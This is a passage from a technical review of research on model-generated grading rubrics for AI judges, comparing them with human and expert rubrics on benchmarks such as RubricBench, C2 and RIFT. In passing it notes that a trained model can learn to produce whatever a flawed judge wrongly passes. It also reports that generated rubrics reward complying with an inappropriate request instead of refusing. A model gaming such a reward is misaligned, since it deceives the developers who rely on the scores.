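Self-preference could also affect how rubrics are revised. In Rubricon, for example, GPT-5 mini grades the answers used to compute the strong-weak edge, and the stronger answers come from GPT-5.1. If GPT-5 mini favors its own family as GPT-5 does, the edge will be too high for some criteria, and they will survive pruning when they shouldn't. Pombal and colleagues didn't test GPT-5 mini, but a developer could check for this bias by regrading the same answers with a judge from a third family. The same mistakes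 matter more when the verdicts become a training reward, because the response model then learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly passes.

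## Whether generated criteria bring judges closer to human judgment

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still disagree with people, because the criteria may reward things people don't care about. To isolate the effect of the criteria, researchers keep the judge and the answers the same and change only the source of the rubric. If the judge more often picks the answer people prefer when it uses its own rubric than when it uses none, the rubric has helped. If a human-written rubric helps much more, the generated one is missing something.

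### RubricBench

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on 1,147 pairs of answers, each labeled with the answer people preferred. It draws the pairs from existing collections such as HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2, keeping only those that meet at least one of three conditions. The first is a demanding instruction, often with unstated requirements. For example, a request to explain blockchain to one's grandparents implies that the answer should avoid jargon. The second is a rejected answer that looks better because it is at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. The third is that judge models made two or more reasoning errors on the pair, such as inventing a step or losing track of a constraint.

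Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each instruction without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged the two rubrics, keeping only the criteria they agreed on. Most rubrics have four to six yes/no questions. For a request to plan a walking tour for elderly people, the annotators could include rest breaks and accessible routes, which the request implies but doesn't mention.

The judge sees both answers in every condition. When it has a rubric, it decides whether each answer meets each criterion and then names the better answer. The table shows how often it chose the answer people preferred, in percent:

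| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

DeepSeek gained 19 points from its own rubric, but it started well below the 50% that guessing would give. The five judges that started above 50% gained only 1.6 to 4.4 points. With 1,147 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so most of these gains could individually be noise, though all five were positive. Human rubrics raised every judge's score by a further 22 to 28 points.

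Some of the gain from a judge's own rubric may also come from step-by-step reasoning rather than the criteria. Zhang and colleagues say the judge without a rubric gives its verdict directly, with no written reasoning, although the prompt they print asks for reasoning. If their description is right, the rubric also led the judge to work through the answers step by step, which improved accuracy in Pan and colleagues' tests.

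*Support Vector Rubrics*, a separate study, repeated the comparison with other prompts and newer judges. GPT-5.4 was right 61.1% of the time without a rubric and 60.3% with a rubric it wrote itself. gpt-oss-120b rose from 55.2% to 59.0% with its own rubric and to 83.1% with the human rubric. The large advantage of human rubrics therefore doesn't depend on one set of prompts, and the small advantage of a strong judge's own rubric may not exist.

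#### Safety

The gap between generated and human rubrics differs a lot by type of task. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

| Type of task | Share of pairs (%) | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 8.8 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Science and math | 23.8 | 65.2 | 84.4 |
| Coding | 23.9 | 59.0 | 88.2 |
| Chat | 36.5 | 54.4 | 82.1 |
| Safety | 7.0 | 25.3 | 91.3 |

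Generated criteria do best on instruction following, where the instruction states most of the requirements, and worst on safety, where the preferred answer is often a refusal. In one example, the user asks for a detailed, fetishistic description of a real celebrity's body. The human rubric requires a short, respectful refusal. The generated rubric lists the requested details as requirements, so the answer that complies passes and the refusal fails.

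Across eight combinations of judge and rubric method, accuracy on safety ranged from 25% to 39%, while human rubrics gave at least 89%. An accuracy of 25% is much worse than guessing, so the rubric must often have favored the wrong answer. But the benchmark has only about 80 safety pairs, and the results vary with the prompt. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Gemini 3 Flash's safety accuracy rose from 36.3% to 50.0% when it used its own rubric, while gpt-oss-120b's fell from 60.0% to 48.8%. No judge came close to the result with human rubrics, whichever prompt it used.

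#### More samples and more revision

Zhang and colleagues found that sampling more rubrics didn't make judges more accurate. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% with 4 samples to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at about 57%. This suggests that generated rubrics aren't only incomplete, since more samples should then have filled some of the gaps. Having the model refine its rubric over several rounds didn't help either. Gemini went from 58.0% to 58.6% and then 58.2%, and GPT-4o mini fell from 46.7% to 45.7%.

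With only two human criteria, chosen at random for each task, Gemini was right 75.4% of the time, far more often than with a full rubric it wrote itself. With up to eight, it was right 85.3% of the time. Human and generated rubrics therefore differ mostly in what they cover and hardly at all in how many criteria they have.

These refinement rounds gave the model no new material, but sample answers don't seem to close the gap either. Tkachenko and colleagues tested Rubricon and RRD, which use sample answers, and both scored below 60% on RubricBench. Those figures exclude near-ties, so they aren't strictly comparable with the ones above.

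Zhang and colleagues also had people apply the rubrics. Two annotators judged a random 100 of the pairs with each type of rubric:

| Who judged | Human rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0 | 61.0 |
| Gemini | 83.0 | 54.0 |

Annotators scored 31 points lower when they had to use Gemini's rubrics, so the problem isn't only how models apply those rubrics. But no one in the test judged without a rubric, so we can't tell whether Gemini's rubrics misled the annotators or just didn't help them with difficult pairs.

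#### Errors with human rubrics

Even with a human rubric, the best judge was wrong about 15% of the time. People with the same kind of rubric were wrong on 8 of the 100 pairs, so some of the remaining errors probably come from ambiguous preferences or wrong labels. The rest are the judge's own mistakes, which Zhang and colleagues sort into four kinds:

- **Treating a requirement as optional.** A user needed a complete replacement for a function in a program. The judge noted that one answer contained only part of the function, then chose that answer because it explained the problem better.
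- **Changing the priorities.** A task called for a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. Neither answer met both requirements, and the judge chose the one that passed four of the five criteria.
- **Adding a criterion to break a tie.** Two answers about drinking water passed every criterion. The judge chose one for its "healthy hydration practices", which the rubric didn't mention.
- **Failing to reject an answer.** When a task is impossible as stated, the rubric may require the answer to limit its scope. In one such case, the judge chose an answer because its code would compile, although the code left out the main logic.

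Having a program add up the verdicts, as is usual, would prevent the first error if the requirement had a large enough weight. It wouldn't prevent the second, because an unweighted checklist would also favor the answer that passes four of five criteria. The human rubrics have no weights, and Zhang and colleagues suggest adding them or marking which criteria are mandatory. A program can't fix ties either, because it would give both answers the same score.

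### Whether the figures carry over to ordinary tasks

Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs in a way that makes the gap look larger than it would be on ordinary tasks. They deliberately kept pairs in which the worse answer looks better, and others on which judge models had reasoned badly. This selection lowers the accuracy of a judge without a rubric, and probably also of a judge that writes its own, but it doesn't affect the human rubrics in the same way. It would also explain why DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini scored below 50% without a rubric.

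If one in ten ordinary pairs were as misleading as those in RubricBench, and a human rubric improved accuracy by 27 points on the misleading pairs and not at all on the others, the average improvement would be only 2.7 points. The share of pairs this misleading is unknown, and it may be rising as weaker models learn to write long, polished answers.

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, provide results on four more ordinary benchmarks. They trained two small models, Tulu 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, to judge pairs of answers, using 5,000 preference pairs and GRPO. They then tested each judge without a rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with one from the larger Qwen3-32B:

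| Judge and rubric | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, no rubric | 73.7 | 64.9 | 45.6 | 35.8 | 55.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B, own rubric | 70.8 | 64.2 | 40.8 | 35.2 | 52.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Qwen3-32B's rubric | 84.9 | 77.7 | 59.6 | 59.2 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, no rubric | 89.8 | 81.3 | 67.6 | 60.1 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, own rubric | 90.8 | 81.3 | 69.4 | 60.8 | 75.6 |
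| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B's rubric | 91.3 | 84.6 | 73.9 | 63.9 | 78.4 |

(RewardBench 2 offers four answers to choose from, and the JudgeBench figure counts a pair only if the judge is right in both orders, so guessing gives much less than 50% on these two.)

Qwen3-8B gained about one point from its own rubric, and Tulu lost two. Qwen3-8B was already right 89.8% of the time on RewardBench, so even a perfect rubric could add only about 10 points there, too few to produce a gap like the 22 to 28 points on RubricBench.

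Qwen3-32B's rubrics helped much more, but they may also reveal which answer is correct. The generator in this study sees both answers before it writes the rubric, and begins with an analysis that the judge also reads. Under one printed rubric, by the untrained Qwen3-8B, the judge checks whether the answer to a math problem is 72 "or does it provide an incorrect value (e.g., 120)". The two answers were 72 and 120, so this criterion reveals which one is correct. If Qwen3-32B does the same, part of Tulu's 15-point gain comes from a stronger model solving the problem for it.

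### Good and poor rubrics from the same model

An average gain near zero could mean that the judge ignores the rubric, or that some rubrics help while others do harm. Kawabata and Sugawara examined this on the hard part of RM-Bench, in which the wrong answer is the more polished one. They first measured how much a self-generated rubric shifts the judge's confidence:

$$\Delta = p(\text{right answer}\mid\text{with rubric})-p(\text{right answer}\mid\text{without rubric})$$

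If the judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.70 without the rubric and 0.72 with it, Δ is 0.02. Most Δ values were close to zero for both models. Among the larger shifts, Tulu's rubrics moved the judge away from the right answer much more often than toward it, while Qwen's were more evenly split.

They then sampled five rubrics for each pair and had GPT-5 rate them from 1 to 5. They kept 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric (4 or 5) and one poor one (1 or 2). The table shows the judges' accuracy on these pairs:

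| Rubric | Tulu 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| Random | 48.3 | 62.4 |
| Good | 58.5 | 74.7 |
| Poor | 39.6 | 49.3 |

Rubrics clearly affect the judges' choices. Qwen was 25 points more accurate with rubrics that GPT-5 rated good than with ones it rated poor, though the same model wrote both sets from the same prompt. But GPT-5 was given both answers when it rated the rubrics, and its instructions reserve the highest rating for rubrics that would lead a judge to the correct choice. The ratings therefore partly reflect which answer GPT-5 judged better, and a developer who picked rubrics this way would be relying on GPT-5's verdicts.

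#### Training a judge to reject a rubric

C2 ("Cooperative yet Critical") turns this variation into training data. For each preference pair, the untrained model writes 16 rubrics and judges the pair with each one. The judge's margin $m$ is the log probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. A rubric counts as helpful if $m>\max(0,m_0)$ and as misleading if $m<\min(0,m_0)$, where $m_0$ is the margin without a rubric.

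Suppose the judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 without a rubric (a margin of 0.41). A rubric that raises the probability to 0.8 (a margin of 1.39) is helpful, and one that lowers it to 0.3 (a margin of −0.85) is misleading. One that lowers it to 0.55 (a margin of 0.20) is neither, because the judge still chooses correctly.

For over 90% of the 5,000 training pairs, the same model could write both a rubric that led it to the right answer and one that led it to the wrong answer, although some pairs needed extra rounds of sampling.

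The generator learns from these pairs of rubrics to write the helpful kind. The judge learns to label a rubric as helpful or misleading before giving its verdict, and if it labels the rubric misleading, it judges the responses again without one. With C2, Qwen3-8B averaged 78.5% on the four benchmarks, about the same as with rubrics from Qwen3-32B, and Tulu averaged 58.3%. C2 takes about 2.4 times as long as judging without a rubric. When Kawabata and Sugawara let the ordinary judge use the same amount of computing to vote over several attempts, C2 remained about two points ahead.

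The ability to reject a rubric mattered most when most rubrics were poor. With nine poor rubrics for every good one, the ordinary Qwen judge was right 52% of the time and the C2 judge about 70%. With nine good rubrics for every poor one, the ordinary judge was right 73% of the time and the C2 judge 76%.

Kawabata and Sugawara also annotated 160 rubrics by hand without knowing whether each came from the untrained Qwen3-8B or the trained generator. A rubric could have several errors:

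| Error | Untrained (%) | Trained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Omits an important requirement | 21.3 | 10.0 |
| Includes an irrelevant criterion | 26.3 | 12.5 |
| Too vague to apply | 33.8 | 5.0 |
| Demands more than the task does | 12.5 | 18.8 |
| Contradicts itself | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| None of these | 35.0 | 52.5 |

About two-thirds of the untrained model's rubrics had at least one error, most often vagueness. Training removed most of the vague criteria but made excessive demands more common, perhaps because a stricter criterion separates two answers more easily. The sample was small (80 rubrics from each model), and the authors annotated it themselves and could notice a missing requirement only if they thought of it.

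### When a checklist helps

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* covers a wider range of judges. GPT-4o wrote all the checklists, so the judges didn't have to write their own criteria. It used six methods, including TICK, a version with half as many items, and one that asks GPT-4o to consider possible answers. Eight judges, from 7-billion-parameter models to GPT-4o, then evaluated pairs of answers from LLMBar and 250 single answers from InFoBench that people had rated from 1 to 5.

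The researchers also tested whether a judge should use a checklist only when it is unsure. The judge first evaluates each pair ten times without a checklist, and its inconsistency is the number of minority votes (3 for a 7 to 3 split). It uses a checklist only if this number reaches a chosen threshold.

When judges compared pairs of answers, using checklists selectively made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and method. The difference was significant with all six methods for both GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B, five for Qwen2.5 7B, three for Qwen2.5 32B, and none for the other four judges. Six of the eight judges did worst without any checklist. When judges graded single answers, none of the 48 combinations showed a significant difference.

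The human ratings could explain why single answers showed no gain. People agreed on more than 90% of the LLMBar pairs, but on InFoBench the correlation between annotators was only 0.353 on easy tasks and 0.519 on hard ones. With that much disagreement, even a much better judge would match their average rating only slightly more closely. The researchers also rounded that average to a whole number, which discards small differences.

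No method of writing checklists was best for every judge. When comparing pairs of answers, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 27B did best with the method that considers possible answers. For differentiating $2x^2+5x$, that method produced an item checking whether the answer simplifies to $4x+5$, while the basic method only checked whether the answer applied the power rule correctly. The smaller Llama and Mistral models did best with TICK.

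#### Which items track human ratings

To find out which items matter, the researchers removed them one at a time from checklists that had clearly helped or clearly harmed Qwen2.5 7B's agreement with people, then checked whether agreement rose or fell. Removing an item reduced agreement for 53.5% of the 2,018 items in the helpful LLMBar checklists and improved it for 42.0% of the 9,157 items in the harmful ones. Most removals changed the result very little, so these shares may not be much different from chance. Single items don't seem to explain why one checklist helps and another harms.

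The researchers then read 293 of the checklist items, mostly those with the largest effects. Of the 89 that improved agreement with people, 57% checked something the question explicitly asked for and 28% checked something it implied. But 87% of the items that reduced agreement were also reasonable, and 77% of those overlapped with criteria that people had written for the same task.

The researchers conclude that human ratings are inconsistent, since people don't always rate answers by the criteria they would write down. But a sound item could also lower agreement if the judge misapplied it. Qwen2.5 7B is a small model, and small judges often misapply even easy criteria. The study can't separate these explanations because it has no human verdicts on the individual items.

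### Criteria learned from people's choices

Human rubrics may have an advantage on RubricBench because their criteria separate good answers from tempting bad ones, while generated criteria describe a good answer in general terms. *Support Vector Rubrics* starts from this idea and tries to use people's choices to learn criteria that separate answers. A model reads preference pairs from HelpSteer3 and proposes criteria that distinguish the preferred answer from the rejected one. These go into a shared bank, and a small network learns which criteria apply to which kinds of prompts. The method also finds pairs that it still gets wrong or almost gets wrong, writes new bad answers to the same prompts, and adds criteria that catch those answers.

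To judge a new pair, the method picks six criteria from the bank based on the prompt alone, and calculates

$$F=\sum_i \alpha_i w_i z_i$$

where $\alpha_i$ is how relevant criterion $i$ is to the prompt, $w_i$ is its general importance, and $z_i$ is the judge's comparison of the two answers. If only one answer passes, $z_i$ is 1 or −1, and the judge then adds or subtracts 0.25 for the answer that does better on that point. A positive $F$ means that the first answer wins.

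Of two answers to the acetaminophen question, only the first passes the daily-maximum criterion ($\alpha w=0.6$), and it is also the better one there, so $z$ is 1.25. Both pass the criterion on when to see a doctor ($\alpha w=0.2$), but the second is clearer, so $z$ is −0.25. Then $F$ is 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70, and the first answer wins. The 0.25 also breaks many of the ties that a plain checklist leaves.

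With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, this method reached 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 83.1% using human rubrics and 59.0% using the judge's own rubrics. But on safety, it reached 83.8%, well below the 92.5% with human rubrics.

This result is far above that of every other automatic method, but it needs confirmation. Zhang and colleagues took some of their pairs from HelpSteer3. They removed the 4.86% of training examples that shared long word sequences with the test benchmarks, but the bank may still have learned the preferences of a particular group of annotators. If the result holds up, people can supply most of the missing information by choosing between answers, without writing any criteria, but it would not show that a model can supply that information without people.

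### How the judge, the task and the rubric interact

A judge's strength doesn't by itself predict whether a generated rubric will help. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek gained the most from their own rubrics on RubricBench, but Tulu, a weaker model than either, lost accuracy with its own. On LLMBar, the Llama and Mistral models did worst without a checklist, while GPT-4o did worst with one of the six kinds of checklist.

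Who wrote the rubric helps explain the results. A weak model often writes itself a poor rubric, which lowers its accuracy. A strong model writes better criteria, but it probably already applies most of them when it judges without a rubric, so writing them down adds little. The gains are clearest when the rubric contains criteria the judge wouldn't otherwise have used, either because a stronger model or a person wrote the rubric or because the judge had been relying on length and style.

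Generated rubrics can add little on easy pairs of outputs, because the judge is nearly always right without them. Misleading pairs leave plenty of room for improvement, but the generator has to recognize what the task really requires, and models do this badly.

The scoring method also matters. In Shen and colleagues' tests, which allowed ties, GPT-4o lost more than 10 points with a rubric written from the task alone. The RubricBench judges always had to pick one answer, and they mostly gained a little.

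Human-written rubrics don't always improve judgment either. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 realistic legal tasks at three levels of quality, set by the prompt. Practicing lawyers either scored the answers with expert rubrics or compared them in pairs without a rubric. The comparisons recovered the intended quality order much better (average ρ of 0.908) than the rubric scores did (0.150). Comparing answers also took less than half as much time. Language models that graded the same answers showed the same pattern.

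The low figure partly reflects the design. The quality levels came from prompts, and if those prompts changed something the rubrics don't cover, such as the strength of an argument, the rubric scores would miss the difference even if they were otherwise accurate. With three levels per task, a single swapped pair lowers ρ a lot. The lawyers who used rubrics also had to score each answer alone, whereas the RubricBench judges could compare the answers while using a rubric.

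The result still matters for generated rubrics because they are usually evaluated by how closely they agree with expert ones. On tasks like these, a generated rubric could match the expert one perfectly and still rank the answers worse than a lawyer who compared them directly.

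## What generated rubrics leave out compared with expert rubrics

Measuring how accurately rubrics predict human preferences shows that a generated rubric works worse than a human one, but not which criteria are responsible. To identify them, researchers compare the generated rubric with an expert rubric for the same task. They can match the criteria by meaning, correlate the scores the two rubrics give to the same answers, or edit an answer to satisfy one rubric and check whether its score under the other changes. A generated rubric can look reasonable by one method and poor by another.

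### Matching criteria by meaning

Matching gives recall and the unmatched rate, which is the share of generated criteria that match no expert criterion. Precision is one minus the unmatched rate, and it can be combined with recall into an $F_1$ score, as in Dhole's evaluation of RubricRAG.

Suppose the expert rubric for the acetaminophen question has four criteria: the dose for 50 kg, the daily maximum, when to see a doctor, and a warning about heavy drinking. The generated rubric has five: the dose for 50 kg, when to see a doctor, a brand name, a friendly tone, and advice to drink water. It matches two of the four expert criteria, so recall is 0.5. Three of its five criteria match no expert criterion, so the unmatched rate is 0.6, precision is 0.4, and $F_1$ is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4/0.9 = 0.44. A generator could raise its recall by listing as many criteria as possible, but its unmatched rate would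 rise too.

Zhang and colleagues calculated these figures for five published methods on RubricBench, using the human rubrics as the reference:

| Method | Criteria per rubric | Recall (%) | Unmatched rate (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3 | 74.1 | 24.8 |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4 | 54.1 | 38.3 |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4 | 76.2 | 28.3 |
| OpenRubrics | 15.4 | 47.5 | 72.6 | 31.5 |
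| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8 | 68.7 | 38.2 |

CheckEval, the best method, still missed 46% of the human criteria. Writing more criteria helped only a little. OpenRubrics wrote 11 more per task than RocketEval and covered 12 percentage points more of the human criteria. Zhang and colleagues attribute CheckEval's lead to the broad dimensions that people choose for it, though its rubrics are also long.

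#### Unmatched criteria can still be valid

The unmatched rates overstate the faults of the generated rubrics. The human rubrics in RubricBench are short because annotators were supposed to list only essential conditions. If a generated rubric had 15 criteria and five of them each matched a different one of five human criteria, its recall would be 100% but its unmatched rate would still be 67%. A generated criterion also counts as unmatched if only one of the two annotators listed it, because the reviewer dropped such criteria from the human rubric.

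This doesn't explain RocketEval's results. Its rubrics are about as long as the human ones, and more than half of their criteria match nothing.

To check whether generated criteria are needless or too strict, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 574 human and 732 generated criteria from 1 to 5 on how necessary they are to what the user wants and on how rigid they are. A rigidity score of 5 means the criterion enforces something like exact wording or a word count.

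| | Human criteria (%) | Generated criteria (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant or invented (necessity of 1) | 10.1 | 17.9 |
| Most rigid (rigidity of 5) | 7.7 | 12.8 |
| Rigid but not necessary | 8.4 | 13.7 |

A rigid criterion, such as a length of exactly 200 words, is fine if the user asked for it, so more rigid criteria should also tend to be more necessary. The correlation between rigidity and necessity was weak in the human rubrics (0.31) and very weak in the generated ones (0.13).

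Claude's ratings are a rough guide, however, because it rated a tenth of the human criteria as irrelevant or invented even though two annotators and a reviewer had agreed on them. It may have undervalued requirements that the user implied but didn't state, in which case the real difference is larger. Even so, Claude placed four in five generated criteria above the lowest level of necessity, so needless criteria are a smaller problem than missing ones.

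#### What the missing criteria have in common

In one of several rubric pairs that Zhang and colleagues print, the user wants generic Java code that converts any SQL query into a query for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and "handles all the cases". No program of reasonable size could do that. The human rubric requires the answer to admit this, define which queries it supports, and implement those. The generated rubric requires a particular parsing library and programming pattern, neither of which the user mentioned. It rewards an answer that claims to handle everything and fails one that explains the limits and offers a partial converter.

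In another example, the user writes "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to notice that the rate is missing and ask for it instead of guessing. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% passes and one that asks for the rate fails.

The rubric for the request about a celebrity's body has the same fault, since it didn't require a refusal. In all three cases, the generator wrote criteria for doing what the user asked, as if that were the right response. The human annotators first considered whether the request made sense. Zhang and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is, but the very low accuracy of generated rubrics on safety tasks suggests that it is common in those tasks.

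#### What counts as a match

Recall and the unmatched rate depend on how strictly researchers define a match. In RubricBench, two criteria match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers. The model Qwen3-30B-A3B applied this rule, and people agreed with its decisions on 79% of 200 generated criteria. That isn't much better than always answering "no match", which would be right about 70% of the time if about 70% of generated criteria have no match.

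In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had three models write rubrics for HealthBench questions. They compared these with the doctors' rubrics using several matching prompts, to test how much the definition of a match affects the result. F1 was about 0.5 with Dhole's prompt, which rates similarity of meaning from 0 to 9. It fell to as low as 0.1 with a prompt that accepts a match only if one criterion logically implies the other.

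A generated criterion can cover the same topic as an expert criterion without implying it. For example, a lenient matcher would pair "mentions a daily limit" with "states that the limit is 3,000 mg", but an answer can mention a limit and get the number wrong. A judge with only the vague criterion would pass that answer, so it is closer to what matters for scoring to count a match only when the generated criterion implies the expert one.

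*Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* (Hong et al., 2026), a study of rubrics for reproducing published experiments, didn't use a prompt to match criteria. According to Skalnes and colleagues, it counted two criteria as a match if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was above 0.7. This removes the influence of the prompt, but the results still depend on the chosen threshold. If one study reports a recall of 0.5 and another reports 0.3, we therefore can't conclude which generator is better unless both used the same matcher.

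### Criteria that a model writes but doesn't select

The generator may never have produced a missing criterion, or it may have produced it and then dropped it from a long list. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) separated these cases in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, using legal tasks that involve checking a company's documents before a merger or a major contract. In one task, a model reads eight documents about a vendor and writes a memo for the committee that will approve the purchase. One of the expert rubric's 73 criteria is that the executive summary gives the total contract value of $43.2 million.

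GPT-5.6 Sol proposed criteria freely, went through the contracts provision by provision, followed people and companies across documents, and started from individual facts to check whether the memo should mention them. A further step restored amounts and dates dropped from draft criteria. For example, if the text describes seven retention awards worth $1.85 million but a schedule lists six worth $1.775 million, the model can write a criterion requiring the memo to point out the discrepancy.

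On four test tasks, the full pool of criteria contained 87.6% of the expert criteria. When the method ranked the pool without access to the expert rubric and kept the top 60, recall fell to 34.9%. Choosing 60 criteria using the expert rubric recovered the full 87.6%. Most of the missing criteria were in the pool, but the ranking had discarded them.

The ranking favors criteria that resemble many others in the pool. Karkehabadi and colleagues point out that this can put several versions of the same requirement near the top and a rare but important one near the bottom. A better ranking might recover much more, so the 52.7-point gap doesn't measure how hard selection is in general.

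The recall of 87.6% is also probably too high. The same model wrote the criteria and decided which ones matched the experts' criteria, and no person checked its decisions. It compared each expert criterion with the six most similar candidates. If it wrongly accepted 5% of the pairs that don't match, the chance of at least one false match among six would be 26%. The method also used checks that the researchers had extracted from expert rubrics for 16 similar tasks, including 119 templates for calculations. A model without that material would probably have found fewer of the experts' criteria.

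The documents contain most of what these rubrics need, and a careful reader will find the $43.2 million there. The daily maximum for acetaminophen can't be found this way because the question doesn't include it.

Adding a new way of searching the documents raised recall by 6 to 10 points, while generating more criteria in the same way added at most 1.5. This fits GER-Eval's finding, as summarized by Chen and colleagues, that rubrics from the same model are consistent with each other but differ considerably from those of other models. Sampling one model repeatedly would then mostly produce the same criteria. The finding also means that a model's consistency isn't evidence that its criteria are right.

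### Defects in generated and human-written rubrics

Experts also leave things out of their rubrics, though matching treats those rubrics as complete. In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) examined both kinds of rubric without using either as the reference. Three annotators described the problems they found in 85 rubrics from five collections, and the researchers grouped these problems into eight defects. AdvancedIF and ResearchRubrics contain human-written rubrics, while OpenRubrics, Auto-Rubric and WildChecklists contain generated ones.

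The table shows the percentage of rubrics with each defect:

| Defect | Example | Human-written | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | A summary must be "clear" and "sufficiently detailed", with no explanation of either | 52.6 | 86.7 |
| Non-atomic | One 10-point criterion covers accuracy, clarity and brevity together | 26.3 | 60.0 |
| Ungrounded | The totals of 30 invoices must be correct, but the rubric doesn't give the totals | 42.1 | 46.7 |
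| Misaligned or rigid | A haiku about winter must include five academic citations | 63.2 | 20.0 |
| Missing criteria | The task calls for a 200-word email with a subject line, and the rubric covers only tone and grammar | 47.4 | 36.7 |
| Redundant | Separate criteria reward "clear writing" and "clarity of prose" | 26.3 | 23.3 |
| Low signal | Answers of very different quality get nearly the same score | 21.1 | 40.0 |
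| Hackable | Any ten advantages and ten disadvantages earn full marks, relevant or not | 0.0 | 13.3 |

Nearly half of the human-written rubrics lacked a criterion for something the task required, a higher share than among the generated ones. This makes it more likely that some unmatched criteria are valid ones that the experts forgot. But the 11-point difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that people omit more than models do. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 19 human-written and 30 generated rubrics. Only the differences for subjective, non-atomic, and misaligned or rigid criteria are clearly larger than sampling error.

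The rubrics also come from different tasks. ResearchRubrics covers long research reports, which have many more requirements to overlook than ordinary chat requests do. The annotators could notice only omissions that were apparent from the task itself, so an annotator without medical training would probably not flag a rubric for a medical question that left out the maximum daily dose.

Qi and colleagues conclude that generated rubrics tend to be broad but imprecise, while human-written ones are more precise but sometimes too strict or aimed at the wrong thing. This seems to contradict RubricBench, where the generated criteria were more often too rigid. The difference may come from how the two studies count. Qi and colleagues flag a whole rubric, and a long rubric is more likely to contain a bad criterion. If 4% of criteria are too rigid, 18% of rubrics with five criteria will contain at least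 one, compared with 64% of rubrics with 25 criteria. The RubricBench annotators also wrote short rubrics and kept only the criteria they agreed on, which would remove many overly strict ones.

The defects are somewhat associated with wrong verdicts. In the OpenRubrics and Auto-Rubric collections, rubrics averaged 3.66 defects when the judge using them disagreed with people and 3.15 when it agreed. The correlation is only 0.16, so the number of defects is a poor predictor of whether a particular rubric will mislead a judge.

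Qi and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.2 could find the defects when given their definitions. For missing criteria, its F1 against the annotators' labels was 0.69. Flagging every rubric would have scored about 0.58 if 41% of them had the defect, as in the sample above. For subjective criteria, its F1 was 0.86, about what flagging every rubric would achieve, and it found none of the hackable rubrics. A model can therefore notice some omissions, but a developer couldn't rely on it to confirm that a rubric is complete.

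### Correlating scores over a set of answers

Researchers can correlate the scores that a generated rubric and an expert rubric give to the same answers, which avoids having to decide what counts as a match. Skalnes and colleagues did this for rubrics by Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5. They used two methods. The one from *GenRubric* ranks eight models' answers to the same question, and Dhole's compares doctors' answers across questions.

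This, together with matching and a test that compares doctors' answers with deliberately bad ones, gave four measures of quality. All results fell between about 0.3 and 0.75, which suggests mediocre rubrics. The measures also showed little difference between the three generators. Qwen was slightly worse than the others on matching and worse than Opus at telling doctors' answers from bad ones, and no other difference was statistically significant. When Skalnes and colleagues used other sets of response models, the correlations changed, but the ranking of the generators stayed much the same.

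Scores from a generated rubric can correlate strongly with scores from an expert rubric even if the generated rubric omits every expert criterion. Suppose the expert rubric requires the maximum daily dose and a warning about heavy drinking, and the generated rubric requires the usual dose and when to see a doctor. A weak model's answer covers none of these, a better model's answer covers the usual dose and the maximum daily dose, and the best model's answer covers all four. The scores are 0, 0.5 and 1 under both rubrics, so ρ is 1, because the more capable models meet more of the criteria in each rubric. If the middle answer also said when to see a doctor, its score under the generated rubric would rise to 1, but its expert score would stay at 0.5.

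The test with bad answers has a different weakness. These answers come from a model following a rubric for an unrelated question, and they may not be bad. When Skalnes and colleagues repeated the test, the doctors' own rubrics scored the doctor's answer higher only about 60% of the time, so many of the other answers were at least as good by the experts' standard. GPT-5 lost only 13% of the expert criteria it had passed when it followed the wrong rubric, and the largest loss among the eight models was 37%. A generated rubric that doesn't rate such an answer as bad may therefore be right.

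### Interventional transfer

The example of the middle answer illustrates the idea behind interventional transfer, the method Skalnes and colleagues propose. They have a model edit an answer until it passes every criterion in one rubric, then measure how much its score on the other rubric improves. If the generated rubric captures what the experts want, an answer edited to satisfy it should also pass more expert criteria. They also do the reverse, editing the answer until it fails every criterion.

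Let $m$ be the number of criteria in the rubric used for measuring, $k$ the number that the original answer passes, and $k'$ the number that the edited answer passes. The transfer is

$$Q^+=\frac{k'-k}{m-k}\qquad\text{and}\qquad Q^-=\frac{k-k'}{k}$$

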